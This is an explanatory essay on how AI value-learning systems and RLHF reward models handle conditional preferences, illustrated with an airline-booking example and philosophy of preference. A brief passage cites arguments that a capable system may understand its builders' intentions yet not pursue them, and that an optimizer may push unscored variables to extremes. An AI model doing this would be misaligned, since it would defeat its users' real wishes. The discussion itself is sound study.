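# Conditional and Unconditional Preferences in AI Value Learning

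## The JetBlue example and the basic terms

A conditional preference is a preference for one option over another that holds only under some condition and may reverse without it. An unconditional preference holds under all circumstances. People often state conditional preferences as if they were unconditional, and a human listener usually infers the missing condition. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn what people want from their remarks and choices have to infer it too.

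Suppose a traveller says "I like JetBlue". On one trip JetBlue costs $220 and a similar Delta flight costs $200, and the traveller pays the extra $20. On the next trip JetBlue costs $300, Delta still costs $200, and the traveller refuses JetBlue. There is nothing inconsistent in this. The remark had an unspoken condition, one on which the preference depends but which the speaker does not mention: the prices had to be close. (The remark is adapted from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* by Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022); the prices are illustrative.)

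Now suppose a booking assistant heard the remark, saw the $220 purchase and saved the note "prefers JetBlue" to the traveller's profile. On the next trip, JetBlue costs $300 and Delta costs $200. The assistant checks the note and books JetBlue. The booking follows the note, but the traveller has paid $100 more for a ticket they would have turned down. This is overgeneralization, the application of a learned preference in situations where its condition does not hold. Because the note includes no price limit, the assistant would also book JetBlue at $900.

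Assistants of this kind are already on the market. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the airline believes such agents pose security risks and may violate federal transport and aviation rules. A booking also requires exact details. "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close," an executive at the travel technology company Travelport told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*. An assistant can't complete a booking without a date or destination, but it can buy the $300 ticket without any error message when a condition on the user's preference is missing.

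### Preferences, choices and utility

A preference is somebody's ranking of X above Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, and from judgements about a single thing, such as "X is good". "I like JetBlue" is phrased as a judgement about a single thing, so the listener has to work out what the speaker is comparing JetBlue with.

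A choice is an act, and it can be poor evidence of what a person prefers. The traveller may buy a Delta ticket because JetBlue has sold out, for example. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states altogether, but economists have largely not done so. The distinction between choice and preference matters in practice for a learning system, because it must infer a person's evaluations from their choices and remarks.

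Preferences also depend on what counts as an option. Economists commonly treat options as bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether somebody prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. Similarly, if the options are simply "JetBlue" and "Delta", the traveller prefers JetBlue on one trip and Delta on the next. This breaks a rule that logicians usually count as part of the meaning of preference, that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. The conflict disappears once each option includes its features, the properties that may matter to the chooser, such as airline, price and number of stops. The traveller can then consistently rank JetBlue at $220 above Delta at $200, and Delta at $200 above JetBlue at $300.

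A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. The three tickets could be numbered 3, 2 and 1. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger result for choices under uncertainty. If a person's preferences obey four axioms, a single utility function represents them, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. Two of the axioms are that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings are never circular.

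In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the human judgements that AI developers collect, in part because preferences depend on context and framing. But preferences can depend on context and still fit a utility function. The traveller's ranking depends on price, and it fits a utility function if the price is part of the option, but problems arise when the description leaves the price out.

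### Reward functions and learning from behaviour

In AI research the nearest relative of the utility function is the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what a system does or brings about. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system to earn more of that reward: the system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts towards the actions that paid. A simple reward function for flights has one weight per feature:

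reward = (weight on airline × airline) + (weight on price × price) + …

A positive weight on JetBlue and a negative weight on price describe somebody who likes the airline and dislikes paying.

Value learning is the attempt to build systems that learn what people value, so that programmers do not have to write it all down. Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that writing it down correctly by hand is difficult if not impossible, because human goals are complex and depend on context, and a goal that omits one relevant dimension can produce very bad results.

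One approach to value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for inferring the reward function and identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

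Many reward functions fit the $220 booking. The traveller might pay any price for JetBlue, pay up to $50 extra for it, or like expensive tickets and be indifferent between airlines. Even a reward function that gives every flight zero fits, since no booking could then be a mistake. Ng and Russell proposed picking, from the reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rule selects an explanation but adds no information about what the traveller would do at $300.

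### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A learner can also use people's comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training the robot or game player to increase the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach behaviours with no obvious formula, such as a backflip.

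The learned scorer in such a system is called a reward model. Developers train it on human judgements to give each option or response a number, with higher numbers meaning more preferred. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could interpret a prompt differently from how its writer meant it, since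 the contractors had generally not written the prompts.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, to connect scores with human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

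P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference counts: as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Economists have long used the same formula under the name of the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

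For example, a reward model might treat JetBlue as worth a $50 discount. It subtracts $50 from the price if the flight is on JetBlue, then divides by −20, so cheaper flights score higher. JetBlue at $220 scores −8.5 and Delta at $200 scores −10. The difference is 1.5, so the chance that the traveller prefers JetBlue is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. If the JetBlue flight is $300 instead, it scores −12.5, the difference is −2.5, and the chance falls to about 8%.

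A cruder reward model scores only the airline, giving 1.5 to JetBlue and 0 to Delta. These scores express the note "prefers JetBlue" as numbers.

| Flights on offer | What the traveller does | Chance of preferring JetBlue, scoring airline and price | Chance of preferring JetBlue, scoring airline alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue $220, Delta $200 | Buys JetBlue | 82% | 82% |
| JetBlue $300, Delta $200 | Refuses JetBlue | 8% | 82% |

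Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For the $220 purchase both models incur a penalty of 0.20. For the refusal at $300, the model that includes price incurs 0.08 and the airline-only model 1.70. The refusal is therefore the only thing in the table that favours one model over the other, and if it never enters the data, training has no ground for choosing between them. (Even with the refusal, the data fit both a traveller who values JetBlue at $50 and a traveller who rejects any fare above $250, which is the difference between a trade-off and a condition.)

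A score based only on the airline also puts no limit on the price. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the others to extreme values, including variables people care about.

The Bradley–Terry model treats whatever the scores fail to explain as chance, which matters for conditional preferences. Suppose two travellers each pick JetBlue on 82% of trips. One wavers each time, while the other always picks JetBlue on private trips, which make up 82% of the total, and never on business trips. If the data do not record the purpose of the trip, both travellers get the same scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore recommends the model for its simple training objective and not as a full account of why preferences vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that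 the judgements themselves are not ground truth, because people make them under particular instructions, often in a hurry, and sometimes about ambiguous cases.

### Three ways of going wrong

The $300 booking is a single visible mistake, but at least three different faults could produce it.

The assistant may never have seen the condition. Its records contain the remark and the $220 purchase, but no trip on which the prices were far apart. No method can recover this traveller's limit from those records alone, although knowledge of how other travellers behave might support a decent guess. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, and the program had learned to detect brightness. It performed very well on held-back photographs from the same two days and poorly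 on new ones. A researcher looks for this fault by examining what the data contain and then testing the system on cases the data left out.

A different fault occurs when the data include the condition but the reward model does not use it. The traveller did say "I like JetBlue when the prices are close", or the records do include the refusal at $300, yet the model gives JetBlue the same lead at every price. The data are fine, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem. The researcher has to vary the condition while holding everything else fixed, and check whether the score changes.

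The assistant may also know the condition and fail to act on it. For example, it may correctly answer that the traveller takes JetBlue only at similar prices, then book the $300 flight anyway. Soares argues that a system intelligent enough to work out what people intended need not act accordingly, so its builders must also design it to pursue what they intended. The argument concerns hypothetical superintelligent machines. It shows that a system can understand an intention without acting on it, but not how often this happens in a booking assistant. Measuring that requires comparing the assistant's answers about the traveller with the flights it books.

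These are separate questions and need separate evidence. A reward model that overgeneralizes when its data omit prices may behave well once it has the prices. An assistant that passes a quiz on the traveller's tastes has shown it can retrieve the condition, but its bookings still need checking. The fixes also differ. More records of refused flights could help an assistant that has never seen the condition, but would probably do little for one that can already recite it.

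## What makes a preference conditional or unconditional

A researcher needs a definition of a condition to check whether a booking assistant has missed one. Two definitions from the 1960s are still in use, one from the economist Amartya Sen, who was writing about moral and political judgements, and one from the logician G. H. von Wright, who was working out rules for reasoning about preferences.

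### Basic and non-basic judgements

Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, calls a person's value judgement basic if they would hold it however their beliefs about the facts changed, and non-basic otherwise. The test is to change the supposed facts and ask whether they would still make the judgement. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes an example from the paper in which somebody judges that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. If they would not say the same were the poor poorer and the rich a lot richer, the judgement is non-basic. Somebody who would condemn killing a human being whatever the facts holds that judgement as basic.

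The traveller would no longer book JetBlue if it cost $100 more than Delta, so by the same test, "JetBlue is the one to book" is a non-basic judgement.

Sen wanted to show that people can argue rationally about values. The economist Lionel Robbins had written that there is no room for argument when people disagree about ends. Sen replied that such a disagreement may still rest on facts. Somebody who says the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output probably believes that faster growth would cause inflation. If that theory is wrong, the person may fall back on "the government should not cause inflation", which may itself rest on further factual beliefs, and so on.

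An interviewer who follows this chain can never be sure of having reached the end. The person's assurance doesn't settle it, because they haven't considered every conceivable circumstance, and the interviewer can't ask about them all. Putnam quotes the claim that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic". A system that learns from choices has the same problem. Leaving slips aside, it can learn from one refused flight that a preference has a condition, but it can't rule out conditions however many flights the person accepts.

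Elsewhere Sen describes a basic judgement as one "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances", which is close to the definition of an unconditional preference. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) uses this description to argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons AI developers ask people to make are non-basic.

A person can refuse an option without withdrawing the judgement that favoured it. Sen also separates compulsive judgements, which settle what to choose regardless of other considerations, from non-compulsive ones, which settle it only if there is no reason to choose the alternative. "X is nicer than Y" is non-compulsive, since X may cost too much or be out of fashion. The judgement can stay true when other reasons outweigh it, so the traveller who turns down JetBlue at $300 may well still think it the nicer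 airline.

### Von Wright and "all else equal"

Von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) analyses preferences between states of affairs with five principles, which *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) restates in modern notation. Two of them are that nobody prefers both p to q and q to p, and that anyone who prefers p to q and q to r prefers p to r. A third is that preferring p to q means preferring p without q to q without p. A fourth is that a preference involving an "either-or" applies to each alternative, so someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to each.

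The remaining principle concerns facts that the preference does not mention. A person prefers p to q only if, for every such fact r, they prefer

(p and r) to (q and r), and (p and not r) to (q and not r).

*Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* (Seligman and Girard, 2011) credits von Wright with the example "I prefer my raincoat over my umbrella, everything else being equal". Someone with this preference prefers the raincoat if they would have their boots in both cases, and also if they would have no boots in either case. They may still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without boots, because those two cases also differ in whether they have boots.

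According to van Benthem and colleagues, this principle makes a preference "unconditional" in von Wright's terminology. The word is misleading because such a preference need not hold under all circumstances. It is an all-else-equal (*ceteris paribus*) preference, meaning a preference for one feature over another when the two options are otherwise the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) points out, somebody may prefer red wine to white in this sense and still refuse the red if it is poisoned and the white is not.

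The framework that van Benthem and colleagues develop makes the differences exact. It starts from a ranking of complete situations, and it reads von Wright's "p is preferred to q" as a claim that every p-situation ranks above every q-situation. Applied to trips, the three kinds of preference look like this:

| Preference for JetBlue over Delta | What the ranking must look like | What it leaves open |
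|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Every JetBlue trip ranks above every Delta trip | Nothing |
| Conditional on private travel | Every private JetBlue trip ranks above every private Delta trip | Any choice involving a business trip |
| All else equal | Every JetBlue trip ranks above every Delta trip with the same fare, stops and purpose | JetBlue at $300 against Delta at $200 |

Read this way, an unconditional preference for JetBlue is very demanding, since it ranks a $900 JetBlue seat above a free seat on Delta. The conditional preference in the table is also demanding, but only for private trips, where it still ranks JetBlue at $900 above Delta for free. A realistic version would compare only private trips with equal fares. An all-else-equal preference depends on which things have to match, and if nothing has to match, it becomes unconditional.

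Everyday remarks often don't fit any of these definitions neatly. Van Benthem and colleagues contrast "all else equal" with "all else normal". A person who prefers red wine to white unless they are eating fish is talking about normal meals, and fish is an exception. The "all else normal" reading leaves preferences in abnormal cases unspecified. It also doesn't include a list of what is normal, and the speaker may be unable to give one. "I like JetBlue" is probably a remark of this sort.

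The wine example also shows how to tell a condition from a difference between the options. The fish is on the plate whichever wine the person orders, and the fish reverses the ranking, so the preference for red is conditional. In the raincoat example, the ranking reverses only when one option comes with boots and the other does not, so the boots are a difference between the options.

By this test, the JetBlue remark can express a conditional or an unconditional preference, depending on how the fares are described. If the fare is what the traveller pays, it differs between the two tickets, so the traveller can refuse JetBlue at $300 and still prefer it all else equal. But the fares posted on the booking page are the same whichever ticket the traveller buys. When the other airline's posted fare is $200, the traveller prefers JetBlue at $220 but prefers the other airline if JetBlue is $300,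 so their preference is conditional on the posted fares.

### Other attitudes with an "if" in them

Suppose a traveller would prefer a refund to a seat on a later flight if the airline cancels. This preference is conditional, so it doesn't apply if the flight leaves on time. Now suppose the traveller wants the statement "if the airline cancels, the hotel refunds my room" to be true. This preference is unconditional because they want the statement to be true whatever happens to the flight. Logicians usually read "if" so that the statement is true whenever the airline doesn't cancel, which means an assistant could satisfy the second preference by booking a very reliable flight. That wouldn't satisfy the first preference, because it would only prevent the cancellation that makes the preference apply.

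The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley build this difference into their account of desire in "Desires" (2008). They hold that a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and the condition under which it applies. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. An ordinary unconditional desire has a condition that always holds. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) illustrates the account with a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa never has one, but it would be odd to call the child's desire frustrated.

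Taking an umbrella when it looks like rain is a different case, because only the person's beliefs change. Suppose they give staying dry with free hands a value of 10, staying dry with an umbrella 8, and getting wet 0. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p), and taking it has a value of 8, so the person should take it when p is above 20%. If the forecast rises from 10% to 60%, the choice reverses, but the three values stay the same. The choice also follows the forecast when the forecast is wrong, whereas the diner who orders white wine with fish knows what is on the plate.

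The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from the logicians Lang and van der Torre, in which somebody wants to eat a plate of sushi until they learn that the fish is old. The logicians also propose that confirming something a person already expected should not change their preferences. So if a choice changes without surprising news, the cause is probably something other than belief. Sen's test does not separate these cases, since it considers only whether new facts would change the judgement. The judgement about the money supply resembles the umbrella example because it depends on a theory of what causes inflation.

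A person who wants to have ice cream this evening usually wants it only if they still feel like it then. If the appetite has gone, serving the ice cream does them no favour. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such desires implicitly conditional on their own persistence. Some desires about the future lack this condition. For example, someone who is giving up smoking may ask a friend to refuse them a cigarette later, however badly they want one at the time.

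Philosophers disagree about how common conditional desires are. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that a child who wants to be a fireman when they grow up has an unconditional desire, and just assumes, without thinking it through, that they will still want the job as an adult. The post defends the conditional reading because that reading explains why the adult is no worse off for having become something else, which seems a real advantage. Either way, the child didn't mention still wanting the job as an adult, and that matters to anyone acting on the wish twenty years later.

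### The argument that every conditional preference is unconditional underneath

Adding the fare to the description of each ticket removed the apparent conflict between the traveller's two choices. If the same move always works, conditional preferences are just shorthand for unconditional ones. The argument has four premises:

1. A condition on a preference is a fact that either holds or fails to hold when the person gets an option.
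2. A full enough description of an option includes every such fact.
3. Given any two fully described options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
4. This ranking depends only on the two descriptions, and not, for example, on which other options were available.

It follows that each person has one fixed ranking of fully described options, and that every conditional preference reports a part of it.

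A traveller might prefer JetBlue for private trips and Delta for business trips when fares are equal. If each option's description includes the trip's purpose, there are four options. The traveller ranks private JetBlue above private Delta, and business Delta above business JetBlue, and neither ranking is conditional on the purpose any more.

The conclusion is stronger than this, however. A single ranking of the four options covers all six pairs, but the traveller's conditional preferences cover only two. The other four pairs compare a private trip with a business trip, and the traveller has expressed no view on those.

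Restating a conditional desire as an unconditional one can change what counts as satisfying the person, even if the restatement preserves every choice they actually make. On McDaniel and Bradley's account, losing one's appetite cancels the desire for ice cream. Suppose an assistant restates that desire as an unconditional one for "ice cream while I feel like it". An evening with no appetite now leaves the desire unfulfilled, so the assistant has a reason it didn't have before to work up the person's appetite.

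### Descriptions are always partial

Nobody can write out a full description of an option. With 20 relevant yes-or-no facts there are 1,048,576 possible descriptions, and with 30 there are more than a billion, which is one reason computer scientists devised compact networks for storing conditional preferences. A longer list of facts would not solve the problem, because nobody knows which facts belong on it. Van Benthem and colleagues have the same difficulty when they try to express "all else normal" in their basic logic, because there may be infinitely many normal conditions, or people may not know them all.

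A defender of the argument can reply that the full descriptions only have to exist, not be written down. This is fair if the question is whether a ranking could exist in principle. But it is hard to see what would make it true that a person already ranks two descriptions they have never considered, each a million facts long. The reply therefore relies more heavily on the premise that people can rank any two options.

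### Preferences may have gaps

Putnam argues against that premise with the example of Theresa, who is torn between an ascetic religious life and a sensual one. If she chose the sensual life, she would rather have A as a lover than B. She has not decided between the religious life and a life with A, or between the religious life and a life with B.

A standard decision theorist would say that Theresa must then be indifferent. But someone who is indifferent between two things is happy to let a coin decide, and any small improvement to one of them should make them prefer it. Replacing B with A is an improvement, yet Theresa remains undecided. Putnam concludes that she hasn't formed a preference yet, and sees nothing irrational in that.

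The decision theorist can reply with an example. Suppose Theresa is due to get the life with A. She has no preference between that and the religious life, so she can't complain if somebody gives her the religious life instead. By the same reasoning, she can't complain if they then swap the religious life for the life with B. After two swaps she couldn't object to, she has something she likes less than what she started with.

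Putnam answers that Theresa wants a life she has freely chosen, so a life that somebody else assigns to her is not one of the options she was considering. This rules out the swaps by describing the options more fully, as in the restatement argument. But even with the fuller descriptions, Theresa cannot rank the two lives.

The example is compatible with a weaker version of the argument, in which conditional preferences are unconditional preferences over only the fully described options that the person ranks. But an ordinary utility function can't represent these preferences, because it gives every option a number, which makes any two options either ranked or tied. A reward model has the same limitation. It would score all of Theresa's possible lives, and its scores would imply a preference or an indifference that she does not have. Such gaps in a person's ranking are probably rare in choices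 between flights and more common in choices between careers or ways of life.

### The other options may matter

The best-known objection to the last premise is an example from Sen (1993), *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. The guest would like the apple but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last piece. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

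A guest may take an apple from a basket when there is another apple in it, but take nothing when that same apple is the only one. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, under which someone who picks an option from a set should still pick it when other options are removed. No fixed ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" produces both choices.

Menus can also affect choices by giving people information. A diner might order chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but order steak when frog's legs are also on the menu, because the diner takes them as a sign of a skilled kitchen. This is like the umbrella case, because the longer menu changes what the diner believes about the steak. For the polite guest, the apple being the last one changes what it means to take it, but tells the guest nothing new about the apple itself.

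The philosopher John Broome defends the restatement argument by including the available options in the description of each outcome, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different outcomes. The guest ranks "an apple, leaving one for others" first, "nothing" second and "the last apple" third. This single ranking fits both choices and seems to describe the guest's thinking accurately.

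An objection to this reply is that it makes the theory empty, because any option can be redescribed in the same way. Suppose that a traveller, at equal fares, picks Delta over JetBlue, JetBlue over United, and United over Delta. These preferences seem circular, but they aren't if "Delta when the alternative is JetBlue" and "Delta when the alternative is United" count as different options. If every option is labelled with its whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so the rule about shrinking sets never applies. Every possible pattern of choices then fits some ranking, and the theory rules nothing out.

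Broome limits the relabelling by counting two outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a reason to treat the last apple differently, but the order of the apples in the basket is not. This limit gives the theory content again, but only by relying on a judgement about what counts as a good reason, and that judgement can't be derived from a record of choices.

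Sen similarly argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Sen and Broome disagree about whether to redescribe the options, but on either view, an observer who sees only whether a guest takes or refuses an apple cannot tell whether the guest is being polite or erratic.

### A learner with a limited set of features

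The restatement argument holds only if descriptions include every detail that affects the preference. A learning system has only the features its designers recorded. Those features are sufficient for a person's preferences only if no omitted detail ever leads the person to answer differently on two choices that look the same in the data.

Whether a preference looks conditional therefore depends on which features the learner records. The traveller may have a stable ranking of tickets by airline and fare, but only a learner that records fares can represent that ranking.

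Suppose a system records the polite guest's two dinners only as choices between an apple and nothing, and sees one refusal and one acceptance. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, which gives a 50% chance that the guest takes an apple at any dinner. The system has in effect learned that the guest is indifferent to apples, when in fact the guest likes them but declines the last one. Adding a feature for whether the apple is the last would completely separate the two dinners.

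A system that records every detail of a choice can't generalize from it. If it labels each ticket with the date, the hour and every other fare on the page, it never sees the same option twice. A ranking of such options can fit any purchase history but can't predict choices among tomorrow's flights, which is the emptiness objection in a practical form. To generalize at all, the system has to treat some different situations as alike, and so it risks overgeneralizing.

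Testing predictions can help somewhat in choosing the features. If adding the fare makes a system better at predicting purchases it has not seen, that is evidence that the traveller cares about fares. But the system can test only features that somebody recorded and that vary in the data. The traveller could have made the condition clear by adding the words "when the prices are close".

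## Telling a trade-off from a true condition

Suppose the traveller says "I like JetBlue when the prices are close". This remark fits at least three patterns of choice. The traveller may put a dollar value on flying JetBlue, which adds one number to a reward function. The preference may apply only to long flights, which adds a term that links two features. Or the traveller may ignore price gaps below a certain size, which can produce choices that no reward function fits.

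### A trade-off needs no condition

Say that flying JetBlue instead of Delta is worth $40 to the traveller. A reward function in dollars is then

reward = (40 if JetBlue, 0 if Delta) − fare.

JetBlue wins at $220, scoring −180 against −200, and loses at $300, scoring −260 against −200. As in the reward model with a $50 discount for JetBlue, one formula produces both choices with no condition on price. The formula is an additive reward, which scores each feature separately and adds the scores, like the one in the flight-booking dataset of Lin, Fried and colleagues.

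The speaker left out the trade-off rate, which is how much of one feature a person will give up for another. The two trips show only that this traveller's rate is between $20 and $100. One more choice, between JetBlue at $260 and Delta at $200, would halve that range.

An additive reward can weight dollars unequally. A traveller who won't pay an extra $100 on top of a $200 fare may well pay it on top of a $2,000 fare, because "close" often means close in percentage terms. If the score for the fare is minus its natural logarithm, going from $200 to $220 lowers the score by 0.10, from $200 to $300 by 0.41, and from $2,000 to $2,100 by 0.05. A bonus of 0.2 for JetBlue fits all three choices, since it outweighs the first and third drops but not the second.

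### An interaction needs an extra term

Now suppose that, at equal fares, the traveller prefers JetBlue on long flights and Delta on short ones. An additive reward can't fit this. On any one trip, both tickets get the same scores for fare and length, so only the airline scores can separate them. JetBlue's score would have to be higher than Delta's to fit the long flights and lower to fit the short ones.

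A preference for JetBlue on long flights but Delta on short ones is an interaction, meaning that the value of one feature depends on the level of another. The reward function needs a term that combines carrier and flight length, for example one that adds $30 for JetBlue on a long flight and subtracts $30 on a short one. Suppose JetBlue costs $220, Delta costs $200, and the reward is otherwise the negative of the price. On the long flight, JetBlue's reward is −190 and Delta's is −200, so JetBlue is preferred. On the short flight, JetBlue's reward falls to −250 while Delta's stays at −200, so Delta is preferred.

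Some interactions never reverse the ranking of the airlines. If JetBlue is worth $60 extra on long flights and $10 extra on short ones, the traveller prefers it at equal fares on every trip. But they will pay a $40 premium only on long flights, and no additive reward fits those choices either. A researcher who compared the airlines only at equal fares would miss this interaction.

### When an additive utility exists

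Economists have an exact condition for when separate scores are enough. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of options that share all the other features doesn't depend on what those other features are. In the example with the $60 and $10 premiums, the airline alone is preferentially independent of flight length. The airline and the fare together are not, because the premium the traveller will pay changes with flight length.

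An additive utility requires every group of features to pass this test. Sun (2015) calls this requirement mutual preferential independence, meaning that trade-offs among any subset of features don't depend on the levels of the others. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that mutual preferential independence also guarantees that some additive utility function represents a person's preferences, under four conditions: the person can rank any two options, the ranking has no cycles, it changes continuously with the features, and at least three features matter. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made independence checks a standard part of building utility functions in practice.

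With two features, independence doesn't guarantee an additive utility. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a five-hour trip for $200 and a four-hour trip for $250, and also between a six-hour trip for $250 and a five-hour trip for $300. An additive utility then implies indifference between a six-hour trip for $200 and a four-hour trip for $300. A traveller could violate this pattern, known as the Thomsen condition, and still always prefer shorter trips and lower fares.

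The standard theorems also assume that features vary smoothly. This rules out applications with discrete variables, as Gonzales points out, and airline is a discrete variable. For flights, one clear failure of independence still rules out an additive reward, but passing every test does not guarantee that such a reward exists.

### Additive value in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers disagree about a similar assumption. James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in euthanasia either.

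Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this style of reasoning a contrast argument. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) reports his objection that such arguments covertly assume that value is additive. If killing interacts with other features of a case, it could make no difference in the drowning cases and a large difference in a hospital. An analyst would make the same mistake by finding that a traveller doesn't care about the airline on short flights and concluding that they never care about it.

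Brown defends a version of additivity using an example inspired by Kant, in which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Adding separate scores for virtue and happiness can't produce that ranking, just as adding separate scores for airline and length could not. Brown replies that "virtuous" and "happy" are badly chosen parts because they overlap, so adding their values counts something twice. He instead adds the value of "virtuous" to the value of "not virtuous, or happy", which is how logicians read "happy if virtuous". With these parts, an additive value function can fit the Kantian view.

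The equivalent for flights is to score "JetBlue if the flight is long" as a separate feature, much as a carrier-by-length interaction term does. Brown accepts that additivity defined this way barely constrains the values of whole outcomes. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* also defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a broader claim called holism about reasons. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Critics reply that a fuller principle can account for such cases. For example, "it's a JetBlue flight" counts in favour of a flight on long trips and against it on short ones, but "it's a JetBlue flight and the trip is long" always counts in favour. Dancy answers that the length of the trip is a background condition that lets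 the reason count, not part of the reason itself.

Both descriptions predict the same bookings if the relevant conditions form a short, known list. The disagreement matters more if the list is endless, because then no principle can include every condition. Nobody has shown that preferences between flights depend on endless conditions, and a few interaction terms may well be enough to describe them.

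Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses a different possibility, which Larry Temkin had raised. For some concepts, the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives may depend on which alternatives are being compared. For example, under a rule that ignores small price gaps, the fare matters only when the gap is large.

### A threshold rule can produce a cycle

Suppose the traveller takes the better airline when the fares differ by at most $40, and the cheaper flight otherwise. They rank JetBlue above Delta and Delta above Spirit. Spirit costs $200, Delta $230 and JetBlue $260. Delta costs only $30 more than Spirit, so the traveller takes Delta over Spirit, and they take JetBlue over Delta for the same reason. But JetBlue costs $60 more than Spirit, so they take Spirit over JetBlue.

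A reward function would have to score Delta above Spirit, JetBlue above Delta, and Spirit above JetBlue, which is impossible for any three numbers. Interaction terms don't help, because they still give each ticket a single total. If the training data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the three tickets are equal. The reward model would then give each ticket in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, although the traveller follows the same rule each time.

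An assistant that applies the rule to one pair at a time could book any of the three flights, depending on which pair it compares first. If it compares Spirit with Delta and then the winner with JetBlue, it books JetBlue. If it starts with Delta and JetBlue, it books Spirit, and if it starts with Spirit and JetBlue, it books Delta.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied this kind of rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. He also described the more general additive difference model, which can represent the rule by scoring pairs of options instead of single ones. The model converts the difference between two options on each feature into an advantage or disadvantage, then adds up the results. If every conversion is linear, the model reduces to an ordinary additive utility. In the threshold rule, the conversion for price stays at zero until the gap passes $40.

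Tversky proved that, with three or more features, preferences of this form are free of cycles only if every conversion is a straight line. A person can therefore have cyclic preferences without ignoring any feature. Suppose each step up in airline adds 20 points and a price gap of d dollars subtracts d²/60 points. A $30 gap subtracts 15 points, so the traveller takes each single step up. Going from Spirit to JetBlue adds 40 points, but the $60 gap subtracts 60, so the traveller goes back to Spirit.

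### Tversky's experiments

Tversky wanted to know whether people could reliably be led to choose in cycles, not how often they do so. He built five gambles, with payoffs falling from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles differed clearly in payoff but their chances were hard to tell apart.

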